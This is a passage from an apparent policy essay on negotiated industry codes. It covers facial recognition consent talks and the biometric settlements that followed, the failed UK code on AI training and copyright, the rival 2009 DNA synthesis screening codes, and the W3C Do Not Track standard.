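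EFF also argued, more practically, that an opt-in rule would keep company databases smaller and leave the police less to collect. It had learned that the FBI's standard warrant to social media companies covered every image a user had uploaded or been tagged in, and it expected the police to ask for face data next. This argument did not depend on a right to anonymity in public.

Industry's main reply was that a consent rule would forbid ordinary and useful things. Szabo argued, in an *Atlantic* article excerpted in NetChoice's *Who Owns Your Face?*, that anyone may take photographs in public and apply facial recognition software to them later. He asked whether photographers would have to chase people down the street with a form, whether a shop would need a shoplifter's consent, whether the police would need a missing child's, and whether people would have to ask every relative before tagging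 them in a photo. The talks covered only commercial uses, so the missing child example was irrelevant. Szabo's other examples do deserve an answer, but it differs from case to case. The legal experts in the same article disagreed that a right to photograph people includes a right to identify them.

The advocates could accept his conclusion about strangers on the street. If a company has no practical way to ask a stranger for consent, it shouldn't identify them. Such a rule would have had little effect on most of the companies in the talks at the time, and Google had already banned facial recognition apps from Glass, its computerised spectacles. Even Kairos, a company that sells facial recognition, sided with the advocates on this case in GreenBook (2015). Participants had raised one serious difficulty, that a broad rule might stop journalists from identifying people at public events, but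 an exception for news could have covered that.

The scenario soon became real. By January 2020 the company Clearview AI had collected 3 billion faces from the public internet without consent, and it later reported 30 billion, as the journalist Kashmir Hill told EFF in an interview. A Clearview user can upload a photo of a stranger and get links to web pages where that face appears, which often include the person's name.

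The photo album is a harder case, because its owner may want the software and a friend in the picture may not. Szabo objected to a duty to get "express written consent from friends and family", according to Eggerton, in *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort*. The objection is fair against a rule that makes people collect signatures before they sort their photos, but much weaker against an account setting that lets the service suggest a friend's name only if that friend has switched recognition on. People without an account are still a problem, since the software has to measure their faces to find out that they match nobody. A code could have required the service to discard those measurements at once. Apple's iPhoto took another approach, grouping similar faces and leaving the user to name them.

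Opt-in consent fails for a watchlist of shoplifters because they will never agree to be on it. The advocates had allowed for exceptions, so the dispute was over how wide an exception for security should be. The company FaceFirst sold shops a single system that could alert staff to suspected thieves, the shops' best customers and "known litigious individuals". Opt-in works well for good customers, who can sign up if they want special treatment. For suspected thieves, a sensible code would instead limit who goes on the list and give people a way to correct mistakes.

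The 2016 document does neither. The June 2015 agenda had included the problem of people losing access to products because the software misidentified them, but the final text exempts security uses altogether, so it doesn't help a customer whom the software mistakes for a thief. Lists are also used against people who aren't suspected of theft. The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to Be Stupid in Public* (2023) recounts how reporters showed in December 2022 that the owner of Madison Square Garden was using face recognition to enforce an "attorney exclusion list", which kept out lawyers whose firms were suing the company. The security exemption probably wouldn't cover this, because suing someone isn't a crime, but the recommendations would then only encourage the owner to put up a notice.

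### Who was speaking for industry?

Bedoya attributed much of the silence on 11 June to who attended. Most industry representatives worked for trade associations, which favoured weaker privacy protections than many of the companies that funded them. For example, Microsoft asked Xbox users for permission before recognising them, and Google's social network left facial recognition off by default. Facebook had enrolled its users automatically, but subsequent investigations and complaints had forced it to switch the feature off in Europe and Canada.

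Bedoya gave two reasons for the difference. Unlike a company, a trade association has no customers who might leave if it offends them. It also has to keep all its members content, so if half of them meet a standard and half don't, it will oppose the standard or stay neutral. NetChoice's members included Google and Facebook but also, he said, companies that served law enforcement and had no dealings with consumers. Through such an association, the least willing company can weaken a code even if it doesn't attend the talks.

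This explains the silence about the street scenario better than it explains the rejection of opt-in in general. By Bedoya's account, Facebook and Microsoft turned down the general rule in person. Microsoft's position afterwards is a little unclear. Flaherty (2015) reported in *Push for facial recognition privacy standards hits roadblock* that Microsoft supported the idea of asking consumers first, while DW reported that it would back an industry-wide opt-in rule only if there was a consensus. A consensus would have required the agreement of the associations that had just refused, so the offer committed Microsoft to very little. Google and Microsoft could also have signed a separate opt-in code with the advocates, but apparently neither proposed one.

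A company can have good reasons to reject a rule it already follows, because it can change its own practice later, but the FTC can hold it to a code it adopts. Microsoft was also developing shop signs that would recognise a customer's face and choose advertisements to match. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation argued more generally, in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA* (Grant, 2015), that companies had no incentive to accept limits on "current or future business practices".

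Still, convenors can act on Bedoya's complaint. Trade associations can't commit their members, so a code could work without the associations' approval if enough companies wanted it. NTIA could have asked each large company, separately and on the record, whether it would accept an opt-in rule for facial recognition on the street if its competitors did. A few positive answers would have shown that some deal was possible, and if the companies had refused, the advocates would have known much earlier that they were wasting their time.

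### State law during and after the talks

Illinois and Texas had already passed laws, in 2008 and 2009 respectively, requiring companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers such as face scans. Individuals can sue under the Illinois law, but only the attorney general can sue under the Texas one. About one in eight Americans lived in the two states, according to a researcher quoted by The Intercept (2015).

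These laws made the advocates less willing to accept a weak code. Bedoya told the *New York Times* they worried that a federally convened group would endorse something that undermined the state laws. In the earlier bargaining example, the advocates lost some credibility by endorsing any code, and here they might also have lost some legal protection. They could also turn to state legislatures instead, and Bedoya advised people who wanted better privacy laws to go to their state capitols.

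The state laws had so far cost industry little. DW described a suit against Facebook over photo tagging as the first under the Illinois law, and Texas had yet to bring a major case. Facebook was asking a court to dismiss the Illinois claims, so it would have been awkward for the company to agree in Washington that consent was necessary. Roberts reports that industry also pushed quietly to revoke the Illinois statute, but the effort failed in late May 2016, about two weeks before the best practices appeared. The administration's privacy bill had stalled in Congress, and *When the Default Is No Penalty* (Kaminski, 2016) discusses how weak a threat the bill posed.

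Facebook later settled the litigation under Illinois's law for $650 million, and a judge approved the settlement in 2021 (Lathan, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion in privacy*, 2024). In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's templates. It cited public concerns and the lack of clear rules from regulators (JURIST, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas for allegedly violating biometric privacy*, 2024).

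Texas sued Meta over the same tagging feature in 2022, in the first major case under its 2009 law, which allows damages of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024 and continued to deny wrongdoing (Insurance Journal, *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit Over Facial Recognition*, 2024). The settlement also requires Meta to tell the attorney general about activities that may fall under the state's biometric laws, after which the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve any objection (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing (Broadband Breakfast, *Texas Finalizes $1.3B Privacy Settlement With Google*, 2025), so the share paid for the facial recognition claims cannot be determined.

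The companies settled, so these cases produced no final ruling on whether a photo service needs the consent of everyone it recognises. Courts and legislators have done more to establish how much a company owes for violations in Illinois. The state's supreme court had ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company could be liable each time it scanned the same person. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint for 250 days could then in theory claim for 500 violations, or $500,000 at the $1,000 rate for negligence. White Castle warned of "annihilative liability" (ArentFox Schiff, *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

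In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the change also covers cases pending when it passed. The employee in the example can now recover $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the violation was intentional, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* (2026). The amendment did not change the duty to get consent. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) notes that the court treated it as a change to damages, not to the standards of liability.

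Facebook's two settlements come to $2.05 billion. An opt-in rule adopted in 2015 could have limited new claims, but it wouldn't have cancelled Facebook's liability for the templates it had already made. In terms of the bargaining model, some companies at the talks probably underestimated what they stood to lose without a consent rule. They had good reason to think that Congress would do nothing, but the Texas law that led to Facebook's larger settlement had been in force since 2009.

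## Disputes over cost: AI training data and DNA screening

The facial recognition talks failed over a choice that left little room for compromise. Negotiators who disagree about cost can settle on a figure in between, so these disputes should be easier to resolve, and some are. In 2009 the makers of synthetic DNA quarrelled in public over how much to spend on checking orders, but still ended up with almost the same rules. But when the British government asked AI developers and copyright owners to write a code in 2023, the talks failed within eight months.

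### Three kinds of cost

A code can cost a company money in three ways. The company may have to pay another party, as when an AI developer buys a licence to train its models on a newspaper's archive. It may have to spend money on compliance, for example on staff to check DNA orders or lawyers to trace the owners of photographs. It may also lose customers to rivals that stay out of the code and so avoid both expenses.

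A payment between the parties doesn't change their combined gain from a deal, since one receives what the other pays, and they can set it at any level. Compliance costs reduce the combined gain, so they can rule out a deal even when the price isn't in dispute. Suppose a photograph is worth £3 to a developer and its owner would accept £1. If finding the owner and agreeing terms costs £5, no price makes the licence worthwhile for both.

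Lost customers are harder to negotiate about, because the loss depends on companies that may not be taking part in the talks. For example, a firm might make a 5% profit after spending 3% of its revenue on compliance. If a rival skips that spending and cuts its prices by 3%, the firm can match the cut only by giving up more than half of its profit.

Payments also cause deadlock when the parties disagree about who owes what. AI developers and copyright owners disagree about whether training a model on a copyrighted work requires permission, so copyright owners regard a licence fee as money they are owed, while developers regard it as a subsidy. Each side's outside option is then the ruling it expects from a court.

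Suppose licences would bring rights holders £100 million if a court ruled that developers needed them. Rights holders put the chance of that ruling at 70%, and developers put it at 30%, so rights holders will want at least £70 million to settle and developers will offer at most £30 million. Legal bills can close this gap. If going to court would cost each side £25 million, rights holders would accept as little as £45 million and developers would pay up to £55 million.

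### The British code on copyright and AI

In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the British agency for copyright and patents, announced plans for a new copyright exception, according to *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The exception would have allowed unlicensed text and data mining, the copying of large amounts of material so that software can analyse it, but it never became law. On 15 March 2023 the government accepted a recommendation from Sir Patrick Vallance, then its chief scientific adviser, to clarify how intellectual property law applies to generative AI, and promised to produce a code of practice.

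In *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), the UK government described a code that companies would adopt voluntarily. It would make licences for data mining easier to get while protecting rights holders. If the parties failed to agree, legislation "could be considered".

The IPO chaired a working group that began meeting on 5 June 2023. Its members included OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft, IBM, Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music, the Copyright Licensing Agency and the British Copyright Council. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright* (2024), the IPO chose the members after consulting industry bodies and aimed for "balanced representation and expertise". The blog complained that the IPO never publicly invited anyone to take part. Neither Getty nor Stability AI had answered the IPO's 2021 consultation,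 but they were opponents in a lawsuit over AI and copyright.

Rights holders wanted to control whether developers used their work, to be paid if they did, and to know which works developers had already used. Linklaters' *UK fails to agree AI copyright code of practice* explains that creators have rights in theory but cannot easily enforce them without that information. Developers wanted to mine text and data without negotiating over each work. According to Linklaters, they complained largely about the difficulty of compliance, because training takes vast quantities of data, the owners can be hard to identify, and Britain had no streamlined licensing system.

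The developer Anthropic made the same argument more bluntly when music publishers sued it in the United States. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* reports that Anthropic told the court it could not gather enough content through licences "at any price". The problem is real, though a defendant has every reason to exaggerate it. Oliver Howley, a lawyer who has advised clients on licensing programmes, says in Mondaq's *The UK's Copyright Report* that finding owners, agreeing terms and dealing with different countries' laws is an immense task even for a fraction of a typical training set.

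In a hypothetical case, a developer that had to clear ten million works separately at £50 each would spend £500 million before paying any creator. A licence covering a whole catalogue spreads the cost of one negotiation over many works, which helps a picture agency far more than an individual blogger.

The group hoped to agree on a code by autumn 2023. It asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. But the full group last met on 12 October, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. On 6 February 2024 the government confirmed that the group had failed to agree, as quoted in Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024).

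### Why both sides could afford to wait

The IPO said only that the discussions had "been challenging", so the explanation has to come from what each side stood to gain by waiting. Getty's lawsuit was expected to settle some of the legal questions that divided the group. In the worked example above, the prospect of legal bills pushed the two sides towards agreement. Here, Getty and Stability AI were paying those bills, and the other members could learn the result without paying. Anyone who expected a favourable ruling had little reason to make concessions before it.

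The government's hint about legislation probably didn't help, because it left open what the law would contain. Parliament might require licences for all training, or it might create the exception that the IPO had proposed a year earlier. Each party could hope that the law would favour it, so the threat was a poor penalty default.

Developers could also train their models abroad. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) named the United States, the European Union and Japan as places where training on publicly available works without a licence is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions. A developer would therefore pay no more for a British licence than roughly what it would cost to train elsewhere. Paying more would have put it at a disadvantage against competitors that trained abroad, over which the working group had no power.

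Delay favored developers, who could keep building models while creators waited for income that might never come. But signing was risky for rights holders too, because a code that accepted some free mining could have weakened their argument, in court and in Parliament, that every use needs permission.

There may also have been no deal that both sides could accept, even if nobody was holding out. If compliance costs as much as developers say, no price would have worked for most of the web, whatever the courts decided. The growth of private licensing since then suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Developers and rights holders do reach deals, presumably most often when one contract covers a lot of material. A code limited to large catalogues might have been possible, but it would have done little for individual creators, and developers would still have wanted an answer about everything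 else.

Waiting for the court did not settle much. The High Court gave judgment in Getty's case on 4 November 2025, but Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. In March 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected any appeal to be many months away.

### From a failed code to no preferred option

A new government tried to settle the question by law. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025 it consulted on four options:

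- leave the law as it was
- require a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining
- create an exception with an opt-out for rights holders and more transparency from developers.

The government preferred the opt-out, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Creators thought that opting out would be impractical and that the exception would reduce the value of their work. Some AI companies and researchers thought the opt-out was too restrictive, because other countries had looser rules. Many responses followed template letters, so the count is a poor measure of opinion. Even so, a code built on a compromise that both sides dislike is less likely to succeed.

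While the consultation was open, the House of Lords tried to amend a data bill to make developers be open about the copyrighted works they used in training. The government refused, but promised a report and an economic assessment to get the bill through, according to Mondaq's *Unfinished Works*. The Data (Use and Access) Act passed on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months to publish the report, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. The Act did not include the Lords' proposed duty, which would have imposed costs on developers.

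Ministers opened new talks in July 2025 with Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, *The Guardian*, Sony Music and several trade bodies. Gill Dennis of Pinsent Masons warned them to avoid repeating the earlier impasse. The new working groups had an easier task because they did not have to produce a code, so no participant had to concede anything. In an October answer to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister said the groups would "inform our approach" on matters such as transparency and technical standards.

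The report appeared on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The government withdrew its support for the opt-out, said there was "no consensus" on how to meet its objectives, and proposed to leave licensing to the market for now. It also proposed to work with industry and experts on best practice for disclosing training data. In August it was still offering to review disclosure practice in its reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty of disclosure.

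By October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, was asking which minister was in charge of the subject. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what had happened to a promised consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and to a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. Three and a half years after promising a code, Britain had neither a code nor a new rule on training, whereas Australia had used a law to get platforms and news publishers to reach agreements, and the EU had put a copyright chapter in its code for AI models.

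### The rival DNA codes of 2009

Laboratories can order a gene online by submitting its sequence to a company that builds and ships the DNA. Scientists used synthetic DNA to recreate poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, raising fears that terrorists might order the parts of a pathogen. By the mid-2000s, many suppliers compared orders with the sequences of known pathogens and had a human expert examine any match, according to Jonathan Tucker's 2010 essay *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology.

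In July 2009, the American company Blue Heron received an order for 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a deadly haemorrhagic fever. The customer was a Japanese government laboratory that presumably wanted to develop a vaccine, and Blue Heron filled the order after a careful review. Software can detect that an order matches a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to decide whether the customer has a good reason for the order.

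Five German companies, which had formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), circulated a draft code in 2008 that kept human experts in the screening of DNA orders. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed to screen orders automatically against a list of dangerous sequences. This would be faster and cheaper because nobody would have to pay experts to interpret the matches, but it would catch fewer dangerous orders. In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer (2017) attributes the automated plan to an American trade association and recalls that the journal *Nature* announced a "standards war".

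The cheaper plan met so much resistance that its supporters had backed away from it by September. In November the IASB finished its code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The code requires a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess every match, and it allows companies to fill risky orders only for legitimate customers. All five members adopted it, and Shanghai Generay Biotech became the first outside company to sign (Bionity, *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*, 2009).

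Blue Heron and GENEART declined. Both said in Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that their existing practices differed little from the code, so the cost of human review can't have been the main obstacle. Tucker reports that they objected to leaving technical details to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. Within weeks the two companies joined DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five firms had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

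The IGSC's protocol also required an expert to review suspicious orders, and Tucker found it "remarkably similar" to the German code. The companies had agreed on what to do but were deadlocked over who would control the standard. The IASB had drafted its code in meetings open to any firm, while the IGSC wrote its protocol in secret and would give only its members a say in later changes.

Late in November the American government weakened the case for doing more by publishing draft guidelines under which a company would flag an order only if the sequence was closer to a listed pathogen or toxin than to anything else. The SARS virus was not on the list. According to Maurer, many executives concluded that they already did more than the government wanted and did not need further private standards, and talks about such standards essentially stopped. Maurer had helped write the IASB code and cites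 its chief architect for this, so the account comes from one side of the dispute. But the final guidance of 2010 kept the draft's method and still did not require companies to screen sequences shorter than 200 DNA letters.

### What it costs to screen an order

According to Maurer, the IASB's process required biologists with doctorates to spend up to two hours on some orders, and the average order cost $10,000. Assuming such a biologist costs $100 an hour, a two-hour review would cost about $200, or 2% of an average order. Most orders don't need a full review. Tucker put the share of the market that involves pathogen sequences at about 1%, although false alarms increase the number of reviews because harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones.

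The table spreads the $200 over all orders and shows it as a percentage of their price. It leaves out the cost of computing and of checking new customers.

| Price of an order | 1 order in 100 needs review | 1 order in 10 needs review |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| $100 | 2% | 20% |

Tucker's view that screening was too cheap to matter looks reasonable at 2009 prices. He argued in *Issues in Science and Technology* that a firm that skipped screening would save little, and that illegal customers were too few to keep it in business. It might also lose large customers such as the drug company AstraZeneca, which already required its DNA suppliers to screen. He therefore concluded that the industry did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best by cheating while the others cooperate.

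Maurer points out that DNA suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins, so once enough big buyers insist on a standard, the remaining demand can't support even one supplier that ignores it. This pressure was limited in 2009 because AstraZeneca attended the Cambridge meeting but carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Big buyers could make suppliers screen orders without settling whether suppliers should pay for human experts.

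Falling prices have weakened Tucker's argument. Diggans and Leproust (2019), writing from Twist Bioscience, an IGSC member, argued in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that screening is a fairly fixed cost and so takes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. They thought the economics strongly discouraged firms with thin margins or low volumes from screening at all. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* makes the same argument. By 2026 the head of a synthesis company was warning that suppliers who skip screening may win the order (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls the IGSC's protocol useful but "largely an honor system"). Companies that screen would benefit from a law that burdened their cheaper rivals, so their testimony isn't neutral, but a fixed cost does take up a larger share of a lower price.

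### The screening rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the government's 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and report flagged orders. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

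Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Major American suppliers have therefore endorsed legislation for the whole market. One of the bills before Congress, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen (summarised in National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes some of the policy's momentum to industry support and expects that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

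### Why the DNA companies converged

The DNA companies' dispute was about compliance costs, which all of them would bear in much the same way. They owed each other nothing, and no unsettled law put that in doubt. In the British talks, any fees rights holders gained would have come from developers. Adding a second subject to the talks would not have changed that unless it saved both sides money, as a cheap system for clearing rights might have done.

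DNA firms also faced less competitive pressure to skip screening than AI developers faced to train without licences. In 2009 five firms controlled most of the DNA market, their big customers wanted screening, and skipping it saved very little. British rights holders had no similar group of big customers to refuse AI models trained without licences, and developers could avoid a British code by training in another country.

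The convergence was less of an achievement than it looks, because the IASB code mostly described what leading companies already did. Its supporters did defeat a cheaper standard, which might otherwise have spread as firms tried to match each other's costs. But the codes never bound the suppliers who refused to screen, and the companies that comply are now asking Congress to deal with those suppliers.

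A law that covers every supplier can remove most of the competitive disadvantage of screening within its market. British ministers have no equally simple remedy, because any law on training data has to decide who pays. The same dispute affects their narrower project on transparency. Publishing a list of training data might take a developer little staff time, but rights holders could use the list to identify whom to sue or bill. Technology companies told the government that they supported transparency so long as the commitments were "high-level and industry-led", while the creative industries wanted mandatory standards to help them enforce their rights.

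## Consensus and the right to walk out: Do Not Track

The DNA companies could each choose which code to follow, but a hundred organisations writing one standard together need a rule for deciding when they have agreed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the standards behind web pages and browsers, works by consensus. In 2011 it began using this process to write a standard for Do Not Track, a signal browsers send to ask websites not to track the user. The talks went on for more than seven years, but the main advertising coalition walked out after two.

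### What each decision rule gives a minority

Suppose seven of ten organisations favour a text and three object. Under majority rule the three lose. Under unanimity any one of them can block the text, and so can a supporter who threatens to change sides unless it gets a concession. Consensus requires only that nobody keeps up a serious objection. A member who would prefer other wording can't stop the text, but the three objectors may be able to if the chair judges their objections to be serious. Consensus therefore protects a determined minority better than majority voting does, and it leaves a lot to the chair's judgment.

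A workshop at Princeton in April 2011, which led to the W3C talks, shows the difference between counting supporters and looking for objections. The organisers offered three definitions of tracking and asked people to hum for the one they preferred. The room split fairly evenly among the three. When the organisers then asked which definitions were unacceptable, some participants rejected the broadest and the narrowest, but nobody objected to starting from the middle one. Even so, a participant complained to Tene and Hughes that humming was a strange way to decide a question worth billions of dollars.

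W3C's chairs decide when a group has reached consensus, and majority votes are a last resort. When discussion could not settle a dispute, the Do Not Track group chose the text that drew "the least substantiated objections" (W3C draft, 2013). Under this procedure, members have to justify their objections rather than just repeat them. But the procedure only compares the available texts, so it can select one that half the group would never use.

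Advertisers who lose the argument over a text have a second veto because they can decline to adopt it, while privacy advocates can only withhold their endorsement.

### What the signal does

When a user switches on Do Not Track, the browser adds a short line of text to every request it sends for a page or an advertisement. This signal does not block anything, so advertising networks can still recognise the browser and record what it does, and they are free to ignore the signal, as Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* explains. The signal is useful only if the companies that receive it agree on how they should respond.

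W3C planned a technical specification for the signal and a compliance specification for the companies receiving it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the signal took only 13 lines of code. The compliance specification would determine how much advertisers could still earn from people who used the signal.

The group first met in September 2011 and had 110 members two years later, according to Inside Privacy (2013). Consumer Watchdog recounts that the room laughed when Jonathan Mayer, the Stanford graduate student, said during introductions that he hoped to finish in a few months. At a White House event in February 2012, however, the major browser makers agreed to offer the signal. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) promised that within nine months it would add browser signals to its own opt-out programme, which let people refuse targeted advertising by clicking an icon on an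 advertisement.

### What should companies stop doing?

The parties agreed that a website the user chooses to visit should face different rules from the advertising and measurement companies that operate on its pages, but they disagreed about what those companies should stop doing. Advertisers mostly took Do Not Track to mean "do not target", so a company would stop using browsing history to choose advertisements but could keep collecting it. Privacy groups, the FTC and European regulators wanted limits on collection as well. EFF argued that companies change their policies and governments regularly obtain stored data, so the only reliable protection was not to collect the data.

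Even a strict rule needed exceptions, which the negotiators called permitted uses, for purposes such as security. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) records that industry representatives wanted to keep detailed browsing records for years to detect fraud and for up to seven years to satisfy accounting law. They also wanted to keep about a year's records to prove that they had delivered the advertisements their clients had paid for. Several consumer advocates concluded that companies would still hold most of a user's browsing history. At least one of these needs was negotiable, because the body that expected companies to keep records for a year said it had waived the requirement when asked to for privacy reasons.

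The advocates offered compromises. In June 2012 EFF, Mozilla and researchers at Stanford proposed that advertisers sort users into groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, using a cookie that identified the group but not the person. EFF and Mayer later suggested letting outside companies use basic connection data for any purpose for two weeks. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping a unique identifier for each browser. Ending those identifiers was one of EFF's central demands.

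### Microsoft turns the signal on

At the end of May 2012, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. In June the W3C group reached a consensus that browsers should not do this, but Microsoft confirmed its plan in August. Tene and Hughes interviewed six people from both sides, and all of them described Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the talks. One said that no trust was left, and thought Microsoft wanted an advantage over Google and other competitors.

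Advertisers had been willing to discuss an opt-out because they expected few people to use it. Fewer than 2 million people had opted out through the DAA's programme by April 2013, in a country of more than 300 million. By July, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) said its members were receiving Do Not Track signals from 20–25% of users and expected the share to approach 50% soon. These figures came from an interested party, and Mozilla's representative asked for published evidence that the signal was spreading so fast. Antivirus programs and network equipment could also add the signal, and a website couldn't tell whether a person had chosen it.

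An invented example shows why the share of users sending the signal mattered. Suppose advertisers will give up at most 2% of their income to get an agreement, and they lose half their income from any user they stop targeting. If 4% of users send the signal, advertisers lose 2% and can accept the rule. If 25% send it, they lose 12.5%, and would have to weaken the rule until it cost them only 8% of their income from each of those users to keep the total loss at 2%.

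The parties tried to restore the original terms before the advertisers weakened their own. In May 2013 they discussed a framework from talks among the DAA, browser makers, regulators and some consumer groups. Browsers would leave the signal off until the user turned it on. In return, outside companies would stop collecting tracking data, and a DAA member that ignored the signal would break the DAA's own code. The framework was an agenda and nobody had approved its details, but it is the best evidence that a deal might have been possible. Many in the group doubted that anyone could stop other software from turning the signal on, and the advertisers shifted their attention elsewhere.

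### The rejected proposal and the departures

Peter Swire, a law professor who had become co-chair in November 2012, issued a single draft in June 2013 to replace one full of alternatives. It defined tracking as keeping or using data that could be linked to a particular user or device after a page had finished loading. The DAA responded with a much narrower definition that covered only the addresses of the sites a person had visited. A company could turn someone's browsing into interest scores, delete the addresses and keep using the scores. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie with a score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. Under the DAA's definition, choosing advertisements by those scores would not be tracking.

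The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) pointed out that, under the proposal, people who had turned on Do Not Track would still have needed the older opt-out to avoid targeted advertisements. Aleecia McDonald, Swire's predecessor, objected that the proposal restricted companies less than that opt-out did. The proposal made a weaker promise to more people, roughly as the invented example predicts. It did no more than Swire's draft to prevent false signals, although they were the industry's main complaint.

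In mid-July Swire and his co-chair, Matthias Schunter, decided that the group would continue with the June draft, which Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported doing. In February Swire had proposed five criteria for a successful standard, including wide adoption and a significant change from current practice, and the group understood that these two might conflict. Advertisers said they would adopt only their own proposal, but the chairs found that it changed too little because the signal would not stop targeting or data collection.

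The decision settled which draft the group would amend, but few members liked that draft. Mayer quit at the end of July, and his letter, *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), quotes eleven objections to the draft. Nine came from advertising associations and Yahoo, and two from privacy advocates. At least 23 issues were still open as the group missed its fifth deadline, and Mayer complained that nobody had stated the threshold for consensus. A colleague replied that choosing a draft was the most important step in two years, so this was the wrong time to leave.

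Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence and communications technology. On 17 September the DAA withdrew and accused him of abandoning W3C's procedures. In a reply included in an email thread from W3C's chief executive (Jaffe, 2013), Swire wrote that he had met the leaders of each DAA member, that the DAA's lawyer had presented the May framework himself, and that the chairs had given about 40 pages of reasons for their decision. He also saw no path to a consensus that included both the DAA and the people who wanted stricter privacy rules.

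### A vote that nobody could interpret

In October W3C polled the group on whether to go on. Consumer Watchdog reports that 22 of the 43 people who voted wanted to continue, but 26 rejected the plan the group's leaders had proposed. Another 66 members had not voted, according to Pfeifle of the IAPP. The most popular option, with 21 votes to 15, was to finish the technical specification before returning to compliance.

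Some advertisers and some privacy advocates preferred no agreement to more talks. EFF said it had lost confidence in the process, and John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog wanted W3C to disband the group. The Register's *How the W3C met its Waterloo at the Do Not Track vote* oversimplified the dispute as a split between advertisers, who wanted to stop, and everyone else.

The members then disagreed about what their votes meant. Thomas Schauf, who worked for a trade association, argued in an email quoted by Cargill (2013) that the group had to respect majority decisions. Zaneis said in another email, quoted by Singer (2013), that it was pointless to debate W3C's definitions of "vote", "consensus" or "tracking". On 4 November Schunter (2013) announced that the group would follow the most popular option, which fewer than a fifth of the members had voted for.

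The group declared the technical specification ready for outside review in spring 2014. The compliance draft that W3C (2014) published in May carried a warning that it "does not constitute consensus". A strict version from July 2015 allowed outside companies to collect data only for auditing, security, debugging and limiting how often a person saw an advertisement, according to Daily Research News' *After 4 Years, W3C Unveils 'Do Not Track' Guidelines* (2015). It did not allow collection for market research, which the DAA's own code permitted. Few companies used the standard, and W3C closed the group in January 2019. Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser that year, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

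### How state law revived the idea

A group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers launched a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, in October 2020. It also adds one line to a browser's requests, telling companies not to sell the user's data or share it for targeted advertising. California law already gave residents the right to demand this, and state regulations required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. For Do Not Track, a 2013 California law had only required websites to disclose how they responded. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by California's attorney general that it had ignored Global Privacy Control, among other violations.

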